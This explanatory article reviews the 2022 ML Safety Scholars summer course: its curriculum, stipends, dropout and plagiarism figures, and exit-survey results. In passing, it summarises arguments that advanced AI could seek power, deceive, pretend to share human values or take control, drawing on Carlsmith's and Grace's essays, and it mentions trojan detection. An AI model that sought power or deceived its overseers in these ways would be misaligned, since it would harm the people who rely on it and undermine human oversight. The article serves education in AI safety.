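# The 2022 ML Safety Scholars Program and Its Retrospective

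## What the course was and what it set out to do

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a paid, fully remote summer course that taught machine learning, deep learning and ML safety in 2022. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran it for just over 100 students, mostly undergraduates, and 63 students graduated. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and deep learning is the part that uses neural networks with many layers. ML safety is research on making these systems robust, monitored and aligned with human aims, including research on reducing catastrophic risks. MLSS was a form of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a research field.

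CAIS formed in April 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile that draws on tax filings. The organizers announced the course on 4 May in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022). They planned for it to run nine weeks, from 20 June to 19 August, but the final project overran and the course took ten. Thomas Woodside managed it, supported by a personal grant for the first half of his work on the program and a CAIS salary for the second. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS and a machine learning researcher from UC Berkeley, produced the ML safety lectures and assignments and worked closely with Woodside on the whole course's materials and policies. CAIS later offered the safety part alone, which its staff called an "abridged version" in *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*.

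On 1 November 2022, Woodside published a long retrospective on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with overlapping readerships. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The students and money for MLSS came largely through this movement. Most public information about how the course ran comes from the retrospective, which is a manager's account of his own program, though a fairly critical one. Woodside notes that its opinions are not necessarily those of CAIS.

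### Why run a course when the lectures were free

Anyone could have worked through the MLSS material alone. The machine learning and deep learning lectures were already online, and CAIS would have released Hendrycks's safety lectures whether or not MLSS existed. A student who needed money to study could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker that also funded Woodside's grant. Woodside accepted that MLSS "needed to provide a value add" beyond these options. The counterfactual (what would have happened to the same people without the program) is therefore fairly demanding, because a motivated student would still have had the free lectures and possibly a grant.

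In the May announcement, the organizers promised students a Slack workspace and regular office hours for questions, scheduled "work hours" for studying together, and a stipend at the end. They chose the subject matter because much AI safety research deals with existing machine learning systems, so newcomers need the fundamentals, and some undergraduates cannot get them from a university course at the right time. The organizers also did not think any university then devoted multiple weeks to AI safety. They hoped students would go on to use what they learned in safety research.

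By November the list of goals had grown to eight. Three were about learning: understanding why AI safety matters, becoming fluent in machine learning and deep learning, and getting to know current ML safety research. Woodside thought students often hear that AI safety is important without getting time to think through the arguments, and he wanted them to respond critically. He also thought that even conceptual safety research, which involves no experiments, requires some knowledge of deep learning.

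The other five goals correspond to things that self-study lacks:

- **Accountability.** People who study alone find it hard to keep going, so MLSS set deadlines and checked the work.
- **Funding.** Applying for a grant intimidates many students, and funders who cannot monitor a recipient closely may be wary of someone without a track record. MLSS staff checked that students had done the assignments before they paid out.
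- **Teaching assistants (TAs).** Getting unstuck alone is slow and demotivating.
- **A credential.** "Self-studying" looks thin on a résumé.
- **Community.** Other students are useful to work with and to ask.

The announcement doesn't mention two of the eight goals, providing a credential and getting students to see the importance of AI safety. When a prospective applicant asked in May about résumés and references, Woodside answered that students could list the course but could not get a professor's reference letter from it. The organizers may well have had both goals from the start, but a goal first written down after the course ended is a weaker standard for judging the course than one they committed to beforehand.

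### The curriculum

The course covered general machine learning first, then deep learning, then safety. *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* contains advice for applicants and the following syllabus.

| Week | Lecture topics | Source of the lectures | Papers to summarize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear classifiers, the perceptron, feature representation | MIT | None |
| 2 | Logistic regression, gradient descent, regression | MIT | None |
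| 3 | Image classification, optimization, neural networks | University of Michigan | 2 |
| 4 | Backpropagation, convolutional networks, training methods | University of Michigan | 2 |
| 5 | Recurrent networks, attention, language processing, reinforcement learning | Michigan, NYU, Hugging Face | 3 |
| 6 | Hazard analysis, robustness | Hendrycks | 2 (optional) |
| 7 | Monitoring, alignment | Hendrycks | 3 |
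| 8 | Systemic safety, existential risk | Hendrycks | 1 |
| 9–10 | Final project (optional) | None | None |

Students who already knew the MIT material well could replace the first two weeks with an advanced track on unsupervised learning and kernel machines, taken from a PhD-level course at Carnegie Mellon. The organizers warned that this track was extremely fast and that TAs might give less support for it. They recommended the standard track to most people, including those who had already taken machine learning, because it covered the mathematics more thoroughly than most online courses.

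The safety weeks were organized by type of protection. Hazard analysis borrows from safety engineering. Students watched the engineer Nancy Leveson introduce STAMP, her method for analyzing accidents in complex systems. They then explained a problem, such as malaria deaths or their own procrastination, in two ways, as a chain of events and through the systemic factors behind it. Robustness is about making models behave acceptably when given unusual or hostile inputs. Monitoring covers ways to spot hazards before they grow, such as detecting anomalies or finding "trojans", hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Alignment, in Hendrycks's scheme, deals with hazards from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Systemic safety concerns the institutions around the model, including whether machine learning could improve cyberdefense or leaders' decisions. The last lectures covered existential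 risk, the possibility of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Safety was scheduled for three of the eight taught weeks, but the deep learning assignments were hard enough to run into that time, and Woodside estimates that students spent about two weeks on the safety part. The discussion readings made up some of the difference, since they dealt with AI's long-run effects from the beginning. In the first week students watched *We Need To Talk About A.I.*, a documentary in which the experts contradict each other, and tried to find a claim in it that had become much less true since 2020. The organizers added $4 to every stipend to cover the rental. Later, students read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century*, on the possibility that AI makes this century decisive for humanity.

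Woodside and Hendrycks wrote discussion readings for four of the eight weeks, including all of those for weeks seven and eight. The discussion questions left room for disagreement. For example, students had to pick the strongest and the weakest criticism of each research area. But Woodside and Hendrycks had selected those criticisms, and Woodside later wrote that the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk. He said he would add those of Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had published a critique of that case.

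### Week five, in full

The technical and conceptual halves of the course met in week five. The lectures covered recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and attention, which lets a model weigh every part of its input against every other part. Two NYU lectures applied these ideas to language, and three parts of a tutorial from the AI company Hugging Face showed how to use ready-made models. The week also included an overview of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Students submitted notes on the lectures. A third deep learning programming assignment was originally compulsory, but the organizers made it optional.

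For discussion, students read Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand the strategic value of power over people and the world. Part of the worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and freedom from interference are likely to help such a system whatever its final goal, so quite different goals could all lead to attempts to gain power. The discussion questions in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* addressed individual parts of the argument. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. One question was whether students could think of existing hazards that do resist in this way, and whether efforts against those hold lessons for AI. Carlsmith also suggests that a system trained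 only to predict text might end up making plans internally without its designers noticing. Students had to give a concrete example of this and say how likely it was.

In another exercise, students had to choose a measurable quantity that looks good for an AI to optimize, then work out what would go wrong if the AI optimized it to the extreme. Finally, they had to analyze four short statements. One was that deep learning cannot be deceptive because it is only matrix multiplication and nonlinear functions, and another was that power-seeking is a human trait that people project onto machines. Students were told to concentrate on the relevant considerations rather than just decide whether each statement was true.

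The week's three papers were *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models; the 2018 paper on BERT, an early and influential transformer; and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues. Students summarized every section of each paper and then described a nontrivial strength or weakness that the paper did not mention, which is hard to do from the abstract alone. The course had no paper readings in its first two weeks. They were added at Hendrycks's suggestion, and in week three students only had to write a summary of at least 150 words. By the end, the course had included eleven compulsory papers.

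### The working week

Most of the course was asynchronous, with a few live hours a week. Each TA held two office hours a week, which were open sessions where students could ask questions. There were 16 a week in total, which implies eight TAs at a time for about 100 students. TAs held them at all times of day to suit different time zones, though most were during the daytime in the Americas. Woodside later found that some students had not known what "office hours" were. Students could also post questions on Piazza, a question-and-answer platform, where one TA was on duty each week. TAs graded every assignment and followed up on missing ones, and Woodside worked at least 30 hours a week on the course.

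Students had to attend at least one of three hour-long discussion sections each week. There were too few TAs to lead small groups, so the TAs split each meeting into breakout rooms and moved between them. In some rooms, students kept their cameras off and nobody talked. Woodside thought the sections had not gone well and decided to hold future sections only if each had a designated facilitator.

The speaker events were voluntary, and most drew 15 to 20 people. Students could question Carlsmith and Karnofsky, whose work they had been reading, and the other speakers were Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger, Sam Bowman and Alex Lawsen. All three taught parts had programming assignments, on the view that someone may think they understand a method until they have to implement it. The safety part also had written assignments, and there was a final exam. Community got the least organized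 effort of all the stated goals. Besides the coworking and the Slack, the staff held one social event, at the start.

### Entry, pay and funding

The organizers wanted people who would be undergraduates after the summer, including school leavers about to start university, but were open to some graduates. Applicants needed differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, but no machine learning. The form, *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application*, asked about earlier exposure to machine learning and AI safety, while stating that none was expected. It also asked about any involvement with effective altruism and whether applicants would be 18 by 19 June.

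The course was advertised as taking 30 to 40 hours a week, including assignments, and each week covered about three weeks of the original university lectures. Students who finished everything received $4,500, or $4,000 without the final project. Over the nine planned weeks, the full stipend was roughly $12.50 to $16.70 an hour. Woodside compares it to ordinary summer research grants for undergraduates and says the organizers deliberately kept it fairly low, because a generous stipend might have tempted students who could already do research, and should be doing it, to take a course they did not need.

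The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded MLSS. Its June 2022 update on grants listed up to $490,000 to pay for up to 100 students (FTX Future Fund, 2022). This was a "regrant". The Fund had given more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, for projects they recommended. Its staff then screened the recommendations, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Full stipends for 100 students would have used $450,000, leaving $40,000 for everything else. Woodside thanked the Fund in his retrospective, ten days before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023).

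The course was organized quickly, which limited who could apply. The organizers announced it only a few weeks after seeing the need for it, and applications closed less than four weeks later, on 31 May. Woodside acknowledges that many students had already made summer plans by then. The organizers advertised through the EA Forum, LessWrong, EA Virtual Programs (online introductory courses) and various EA groups, and word of mouth spread the news somewhat further. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 were admitted. Woodside describes those admitted without a background in EA as a small group. He does not disclose how the organizers chose students, to keep future applicants from gaming the process, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the students' later performance reflects the selection and how much the teaching.

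## What the program's records show about who finished

Woodside counted 63 graduates and 41 dropouts, so about 61% of the 104 students finished MLSS.

The graduation rate depends partly on a rule that he changed during the course. At first, students had to pass every assignment, usually with a mark of at least 70%. About six of them probably would not have graduated in time, so he let students graduate if they passed all but two assignments. Under the original rule, about 57 students would have graduated, or 55%. In a future course he would probably announce the allowance at the start, so that students could choose which assignments to skip. Announcing it earlier might also have kept some of the people who gave up before the rule changed.

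BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, later had roughly similar figures. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. The comparison is loose because attending a session is much easier than passing nearly every assignment in a full-time course.

The MLSS graduates lived in 14 countries, with 32 graduates in the United States. Half were in their first or second year of university that autumn. Many already had machine learning experience: 48% had taken an online course in it, 34% had taken a machine learning or deep learning course at their university, and 26% had used machine learning in a job. Woodside does not give the same breakdown for the students who left, so the evidence on how they differed comes from the reasons they gave for leaving and from two statistical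 analyses.

### Why students left

The table shows the reasons for leaving that Woodside recorded. A student could have more than one reason, so the counts add up to 56 for 41 people. The percentages are out of all the women or all the men in the course, including those who graduated.

| Reason | Students | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | 20% | 9% |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | 13% | 8% |
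| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 | 13% | 11% |
| Had plagiarized | 8 | 17% | 5% |
| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| Work or school | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Confused by staff miscommunication about expectations | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 6 | 7% | 5% |

Woodside thinks that being more explicit about the workload would have prevented much of this. Applicants had to confirm that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later told him they had assumed the figure was exaggerated. Fewer than half of the graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week, so the figure was in fact high for many of them. For a future course, he would warn applicants more bluntly that earlier students had thought the workload was exaggerated and had been wrong.

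A warning could have helped only the dropouts who cited difficulty, other things they wanted to do, or work and school. They made up at most 23 of the 41 dropouts, and possibly fewer because the reasons overlap. A warning would also work partly by discouraging people from applying, which would raise the completion rate but could add graduates only if others took their places. Others probably would have, since there were more than four applicants for every place.

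TARA, a later AI safety course, used a bond to discourage people from dropping out. According to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, participants paid 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they completed the program. A bond would have suited MLSS poorly, because MLSS aimed partly to reach students who could not afford to study unpaid.

The late announcement may also have contributed. One graduate wrote that they could have set aside the right amount of time if they had known about the course sooner. Within hours of the announcement, a commenter on *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* suggested giving more notice next time. Woodside agreed, but he saw some benefit in keeping applications open fairly late for students who had failed to get other summer positions because they didn't know machine learning.

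### What predicted grades and dropping out

The staff ran two regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others fixed. In the first, they tried to predict the graduates' grades from gender, being from the United States, having taken an online machine learning course, multivariable calculus or advanced mathematics, and having completed a reading group such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory AI safety course. They also included several undisclosed factors from their assessment of the applications. None of these factors had a significant relationship with grades.

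Preparation may still have mattered. The analysis covered only 63 people, and many of those who had struggled most had already left. Grades may also have varied little, because students who failed an assignment could resubmit it and nearly always passed.

The list of factors also omits programming ability. Woodside says some students clearly could not program at the level required. The organizers had warned applicants that the course would not teach programming, but the *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* only listed it among the prerequisites that applicants could say they had completed. Woodside recommends that a future form require evidence that applicants are comfortable writing a fairly large amount of code.

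The second regression used the same factors to predict who dropped out, and only gender was significant. Women were more likely to leave, with an odds ratio of 5.5 (80% confidence interval: 2.6 to 12). An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of dropping out are the number of people who leave divided by the number who stay, not by the whole group, so a ratio of 5.5 does not mean that women were 5.5 times as likely to leave.

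Woodside does not publish the underlying counts, but they can be estimated from his percentages. The percentages of women who left for each reason correspond to whole numbers of people only if the course had about 30 women. Women made up 19% of the 63 graduates, or 12 people, so about 18 of the 30 women left (60%), compared with 23 of the other 74 students (31%). Women were therefore about twice as likely to leave, with a crude odds ratio of about 3.3.

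The regression's figure is higher than 3.3, presumably because it adjusts for the other factors. It may also be somewhat inflated, as often happens when a model has many factors and few cases (here, 41 dropouts).

The staff also did not have self-reported gender for every student, because only graduates took the exit survey that asked for it. For this analysis, they judged each student's gender themselves. The crude estimate mixes those judgments with the graduates' self-reports. About two graduates described themselves as nonbinary or other, and if the staff had counted them as women, the crude ratio would fall to about 2.2.

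Woodside reports an 80% confidence interval, which comes from a method that misses the true value one time in five. Most researchers report 95% intervals, which miss it one time in twenty. On a logarithmic scale, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimate and a 95% interval extends 1.96, so widening Woodside's interval to 95% gives a range of about 1.7 to 18. This still excludes 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be anywhere from modest to very large.

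The reasons women left more often are much less clear. Woodside points to personal, family and health reasons and other commitments. He also notes that staff detected more plagiarism among women. These comparisons involve very few people. For example, the 17% of women who left after plagiarizing represents five women.

The percentages also don't match the total counts for three of the reasons. If there were 30 women and 74 men, the percentages work out to 12 students who found the content harder or more time-consuming than expected, compared with a total count of 8. They work out to 10 who wanted to spend time on other things, compared with a count of 12, and 9 who had plagiarized, compared with a count of 8. The gender gap in dropping out is therefore much better established than any explanation of it.

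Students who had dropped out gave Woodside much the same feedback as everyone else. Many wanted a lower workload, and some suggested a lighter track for people with other commitments. He regrets not spending more time following up with students who were falling behind, especially women, and thinks more individual support early in the course would have helped. TAs contacted students about missing assignments, but by then the students were already late. He suggests giving each student a dedicated TA who checks in every week, which would have meant about 13 students for each of the eight TAs. He would also let students book time with a TA, because struggling students could not always get all their questions answered in open office hours.

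### Plagiarism

The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, or about 18% of those who started. Eight of them had plagiarism recorded as a reason for leaving, and Woodside does not say how many of the other eleven graduated. He keeps the detection methods private to protect the process, so outsiders cannot judge how many cases the staff missed or how many of the suspected students were innocent. It is also unclear what he counted as plagiarism. A reader asked below the post whether he meant students who had worked together and submitted similar work, or mostly students who had copied others' work against their wishes.

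The number surprised Woodside, who had "naively assumed" that people involved in EA would not plagiarize. Some of the suspected students came from the small group without an EA background, but he found no significant relationship between EA background and plagiarism. Students who were struggling with the assignments plagiarized more. At least two seem to have enrolled with no interest in the content, intending to plagiarize everything and collect the stipend. The staff expelled them without paying it.

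Woodside accepts that the stipends probably increased plagiarism, but he thinks the benefit of including very good students who could not have taken part without the money easily outweighs this. The evidence for that benefit comes from an exit survey of graduates that covered the stipend, but nobody has estimated how much cheating an unpaid course would have had. Money was most clearly the motive for his two expelled students, who are a small part of the 19.

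Part of the problem was that the course began without a detailed written policy. Woodside spoke to one student who seemed not to know what counts as plagiarism in a programming assignment, where the boundary is less obvious than in an essay because programmers routinely reuse code. For one of the deep learning assignments, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* even directed students to an existing implementation for pieces of code they would need. The deep learning assignments came from a public University of Michigan course, so students could probably have found solutions online, though Woodside does not say whether anyone did. He recommends writing a policy with many examples as early as possible and giving students a "scarier" warning at the start.

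### Deadlines and extensions

Woodside attributes some of the dropping out and cheating to his deadlines. Assignments were typically due a week after the relevant week ended, so week five's work was due on the Monday that began week seven. He chose this schedule because it is typical of university classes. But university students who put off an assignment still have to go to class, whereas MLSS students could put off the recorded lectures too, so many did not start a week's material until the following week.

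They then had to do a lot at once. A student who started week five late, for example, would be writing up its lectures and summarizing its three papers in week six, when the course had moved on to safety. The May plan already included this lag, with the third deep learning assignment due during the first week on safety. Woodside recommends frequent, spaced-out deadlines immediately after students are supposed to have done the work.

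During the course he extended deadlines for everyone several times, because most students were clearly behind, and he canceled one assignment. This gave people time to catch up, but it also kept changing the requirements. One graduate, who called the course "something of an experiment", advised "changing more between runs and less within them".

Individual extensions were officially much harder to get. In May, an applicant with exams in the first week asked whether they could still apply. Woodside replied in the comments on *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that short absences were fine, but he would not give extensions for them. Early in the course, he was reluctant to give extensions without a good reason, such as illness, because the course had little room to run past the end of the summer. He had not really considered what to do about students who tried hard but still could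 not finish on time.

Woodside says some such students asked for an extension anyway, and the staff nearly always gave them one, while others dropped out or plagiarized. The rule therefore mainly hurt students who believed it. He now considers the strict policy a mistake. He would instead give everyone a number of late days to use for any reason, and make clear that further extensions were available for health, personal or family reasons. He suspects that this would have kept more students in the course, particularly those who hesitated to ask, and that it could have helped retain women.

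Some of the records fit this account. Students rarely failed the assignments they submitted, but it was not uncommon for them to submit nothing, which suggests that many lacked time more than ability. Copied work would have hidden some failures, though. Struggling students also plagiarized at a higher rate, which fits the account too.

But Woodside inferred this explanation from watching the course and talking to students, and he did not test it. None of the recorded reasons for leaving mentions extensions, and he says he can't tell how many people left because they expected to be refused one, though he suspects some did. The workload could have produced the same pattern under any schedule, in which case cutting the syllabus would help more than moving the deadlines. Unless the late days were generous, frequent deadlines could also be harder on students with jobs or family responsibilities,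 who have less freedom to work at set times.

A second MLSS could have tested these remedies, but CAIS discontinued the course, as its staff noted in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). Its replacement, the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, required only 5 to 10 hours a week, according to its announcement, so even a much higher completion rate there would not show whether late days or tighter deadlines work in a full-time course.

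## What the graduates said in the exit survey

Woodside's records cover everyone who started MLSS but contain little about what students thought of it. For that he relied on an anonymous survey, which all 63 graduates filled in at the end of the course. CAIS paid the final stipends only to students who confirmed on a second form, under their own names, that they had completed the survey. This allowed the staff to require answers without knowing who had written which.

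A 100% response rate is unusual. *A structured approach to developing an introductory statistics course for graduate students* reported rates of 66% and 72% for two runs of a university course, and warned that less engaged students may have been the ones who didn't answer. At MLSS, the less engaged graduates answered too. Some may have clicked through the questions just to get paid, but criticizing the program did not put their stipends at risk.

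None of the 41 dropouts took the survey, and Woodside acknowledges that this biases the results. The gap is worse than ordinary nonresponse because some of them left for reasons a course survey should pick up, such as the difficulty of the material. *Putting the Questions First* describes the same problem in an online animal ethics course at the University of Vienna, where 44% of the students who registered for the exam later withdrew and only those who took it received the evaluation form. Woodside asked MLSS dropouts for feedback separately, so their views don't appear in the survey percentages.

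### Who answered

The graduates came from about 40 universities, with the largest groups at Georgia Tech (six) and UC Berkeley (five). The most common countries were the United States (32), the United Kingdom (eight) and Canada (five). Men made up 78%. That autumn, 18% were in their first year of university, 32% in their second, 21% in their third and 15% in their fourth. Another 15% had already finished their undergraduate degrees.

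Woodside reports that 90% of the graduates had previously had some contact with EA or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. Only about six graduates were new to both EA and AI safety, which is unsurprising because the organizers advertised mainly through EA channels. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how the course would affect ordinary computer science students, who might find the arguments less persuasive or might have more to learn from them.

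### Views on AI safety

Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70%) said MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. Among all 104 students who started, the share would be between 42%, if none of the dropouts became more concerned, and 82%, if all of them did.

Evaluators of AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on a research project with a mentor, made the same worst-case assumption. The camp had commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors were camp alumni. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) found that 4 of 24 survey respondents considered the camp pivotal in their starting alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate falls from 17% of respondents to 1.6% of all 249 participants. The MLSS figure falls much less under this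 assumption because well over half of the students answered. Holton and Yagudin also looked up the careers of 101 participants and judged that 8 had plausibly changed direction after the camp. They trusted that figure more than either survey figure. MLSS had no similar career data when Woodside wrote his retrospective, though he planned a follow-up survey.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the missing dropouts. People asked whether something changed their mind often report what they think now instead of how much their view changed. Graham and Coppock (2021) call this response substitution in *Asking About Attitude Change*. One of their examples is a 2017 poll of Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct against underage women. In the poll, 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support Moore. Graham and Coppock think these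 voters mostly meant that they supported Moore anyway.

They also compared such questions with randomized experiments, in which some people received a piece of information and others did not. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the answers pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment, according to the paper's *Errata*. An alternative format asks people for their current view and then what they would have thought without the information. Its answers pointed in the opposite direction in only 3 of 20. For MLSS, this would have meant asking graduates how important AI safety was, and then how they would have answered if they had never taken the course.

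Political polls are an imperfect comparison, because voters have party loyalties to express and have usually heard only a sentence or two of new information, whereas MLSS students spent a summer on the material. The course probably changed some minds. But a graduate who already thought AI safety was extremely important might well have chosen "more important" to express that view, and there could have been many such graduates, since 90% had had earlier contact with the field. Some of the 18 who chose neither "more" nor "less" may also have been so concerned already that the course could not have increased their concern.

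Measuring views at the start would have helped. Lumley (2022), a biostatistician writing about opinion polls, considers repeating a question over time much better than asking people whether they have changed. The *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* asked what applicants had read about AI safety, but not how important they thought it was. An application would have been a bad place to ask, since people competing for a paid spot have a reason to sound concerned. An anonymous survey in the first week would have avoided that problem and recorded the views of most people who later dropped out. Even then, the course would not account for all of a change over the summer, because students this interested would probably have kept reading about AI safety anyway.

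Becoming more concerned is also different from understanding the arguments. Woodside had wanted students to respond critically to the case for AI risk, and a result as lopsided as 44 to 1 could come from careful thought or from a one-sided reading list. He later wanted to add Katja Grace's critique, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, but he could not have assigned it during the course. The essay is dated 31 August, after the course had ended (Grace, 2022), and AI Impacts, the research group that hosts it, posted it on its blog in October (AI Impacts, 2022).

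Grace breaks the standard case into three steps: superhuman AI systems are likely to have goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for humans, and systems with such goals could take control of the future. She looks for gaps in each step, and on the first she argues that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A system that always does whatever best achieves its goal has a reason to seize any resource that might help. But she can imagine a system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. If the first kind tends to cause damage, customers may prefer the second. MLSS students had read Carlsmith's report, which relies on the idea that very different goals lead to seeking power, so this objection would have gone well with it.

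On the second step, Grace questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. Others had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. She compares this to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face. Systems that learn from many pictures of faces rarely make that mistake, and systems that learn values from many examples might not either. She accepts that this wouldn't help with an AI that only pretended to share human values, and says that some of the gaps she points out can probably be filled. An exercise on the essay could have asked students to fill them, which would have tested their understanding better than asking whether they had become more concerned.

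The survey also asked about careers. Woodside concludes that many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety and that MLSS made them more confident in that choice. The program reduced some students' desire to do the research, but he does not think this is necessarily bad, because many had joined to test whether the work suited them. At least one graduate was "still fairly unsure how good a fit I am" and doubted that the course had time to address the question. This doubt is plausible, since the final project, the part most like research, was optional.

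### Hours and the stipend

Of the graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week on MLSS, and 78% reported more than 20. The 53% who reported 30 hours or fewer seem hard to reconcile with Woodside's draft warning to future applicants that the course "really did take them 30-40 hours a week".

Both could be true of different people. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* had said that the time would depend on "speed and prior knowledge", and about half of the graduates had already taken an online machine learning course. Students who would have needed 40 hours were presumably more likely to leave, which would lower the average among those who stayed. The graduates' answers are also rough, because they were estimating a typical week in a course where many people fell behind and then caught up. Still, an applicant who reads that everyone needs 30 to 40 hours, and then hears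 from a former student who spent 20, has a reason to ignore the warning. Publishing the spread of hours, preferably by how much machine learning people already knew, would be more accurate and probably more convincing.

The hours show that most graduates put in a lot of work. Woodside treats them as a sign that MLSS kept students accountable, but a student might work 30 hours a week because of the deadlines, the money or their own interest, and no comparable group studied the same lectures alone.

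Most graduates said they would not have done MLSS without the stipend. Woodside takes this to mean that the stipend let more than 30 motivated students graduate who otherwise could not have taken part. "Could not" may be too strong for some of them, since a student might have turned down an unpaid course because they had no other way to pay the rent or just because they had a better-paid offer. The answers also don't show what these students would have done instead. Some might have studied the same free lectures with a grant.

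Five graduates said they had joined mainly for the stipend, while nearly all said they were interested in learning about ML safety. Woodside calls the five a small price to pay, and their stipends cost at most $22,500 at the full rate. CAIS spent more on people who would have come anyway. If most graduates needed the stipend to attend, at most 31 did not, and their stipends would have cost up to $139,500. Some of that money may still have been useful, because students received the final payment only if they finished. One graduate said incentives had made it easier to do useful but tedious work such as summarizing papers.

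Most graduates (78%) said the stipend was about the right size. As Woodside points out, they had all joined knowing what it was, so people who found it far too low probably would not have enrolled. The stipend was $500 a week over the nine planned weeks, similar to what the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at UC Berkeley, had previously paid. That center had since raised its rate for the following year, and Woodside thought he might raise his slightly too. Hourly pay varied a lot with the hours students reported. Over the ten weeks the course actually took, a student who worked 20 hours a week earned $22.50 an hour, and one who worked 40 earned $11.25.

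### Differences between groups

The staff tested whether nine of the survey outcomes varied with gender, class year or region. Five were about the program itself: completing the final project, working 30 or more hours a week, finding MLSS "very useful", finding it "very enjoyable", and recommending it to a friend. The other four were about AI safety: taking steps toward an ML safety career, putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above 50%, and coming to think, because of MLSS, that AI safety was more important and that they were a good fit for working in it.

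Woodside reports only a few significant results. Graduates in Asia were the least likely to report 30 or more hours a week, and those in Europe were the most likely. Students in their first two years of university were more likely to say MLSS had made them think they were a good fit, and students in the United States were less likely to say so than those elsewhere.

Testing nine outcomes against three characteristics takes 27 tests, so some will look significant by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Woodside does not state his threshold for these tests, but he gives an 80% confidence interval for the gender gap in dropping out, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. The table shows what to expect under each threshold if the groups did not differ and the tests were independent.

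| Expected from chance alone in 27 tests | 5% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of significant results | 1.35 | 5.4 |
| Probability of at least one | 75% | 99.8% |
| Probability of at least three | 15% | 93% |

Woodside found three significant relationships, between region and hours, class year and fit, and region and fit. That is somewhat more than chance would usually produce at a 5% threshold, but fewer than it would be expected to produce at 20%. This calculation is approximate because the outcomes overlap (someone who enjoyed the course probably also recommended it) and comparing several regions involves more than one test.

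Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for types of patient who respond differently to a treatment. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes one remedy, which is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For MLSS this would mean counting a result only if chance alone would produce it less than about 0.2% of the time. Another remedy is to name the expected differences in advance, as researchers did in *What is the effect of a decision aid in potentially vulnerable parents?*, a study with 55 comparisons.

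The groups were also very small. Woodside's list of countries includes only six or seven graduates from Asia, depending on whether Turkey is counted, so one or two people could have produced the difference in hours. The finding about younger students is easier to believe, because people who have just started university probably know less about what suits them and have more to find out, but it would still need checking in a second group. Small numbers also weaken the results that were not significant. With only 12 women among the graduates, the survey could easily have missed a real difference between women's and men's experience of the course.

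### Changes to the teaching

Woodside's main curriculum recommendation was to cut the machine learning part and give more time to deep learning, which 62% of graduates rated "very useful" in the survey. He judged that the machine learning weeks had been less useful and that the deep learning content had gone too fast. He also wanted more time for safety. Cutting the machine learning part would free two weeks. One could make up for the week that safety had lost to deep learning assignments, and the other could extend deep learning beyond the roughly four weeks it had actually taken.

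The case for cutting machine learning is weaker for beginners. Many graduates had studied it before, and an applicant had already asked in May whether people who knew it could skip those weeks. Students new to the material may have got much more out of it, but they may also have been more likely to drop out and miss the survey. Without those weeks, beginners would have to learn the basics alone, and MLSS existed partly because people find that hard. CAIS's shorter successor course, the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, went further and assumed a background in deep learning. In 2023, Woodside suggested that someone looking for an equivalent to MLSS take one of the many online machine learning courses first. A reasonable compromise would have been to keep the opening weeks for beginners and let everyone else start with deep learning.

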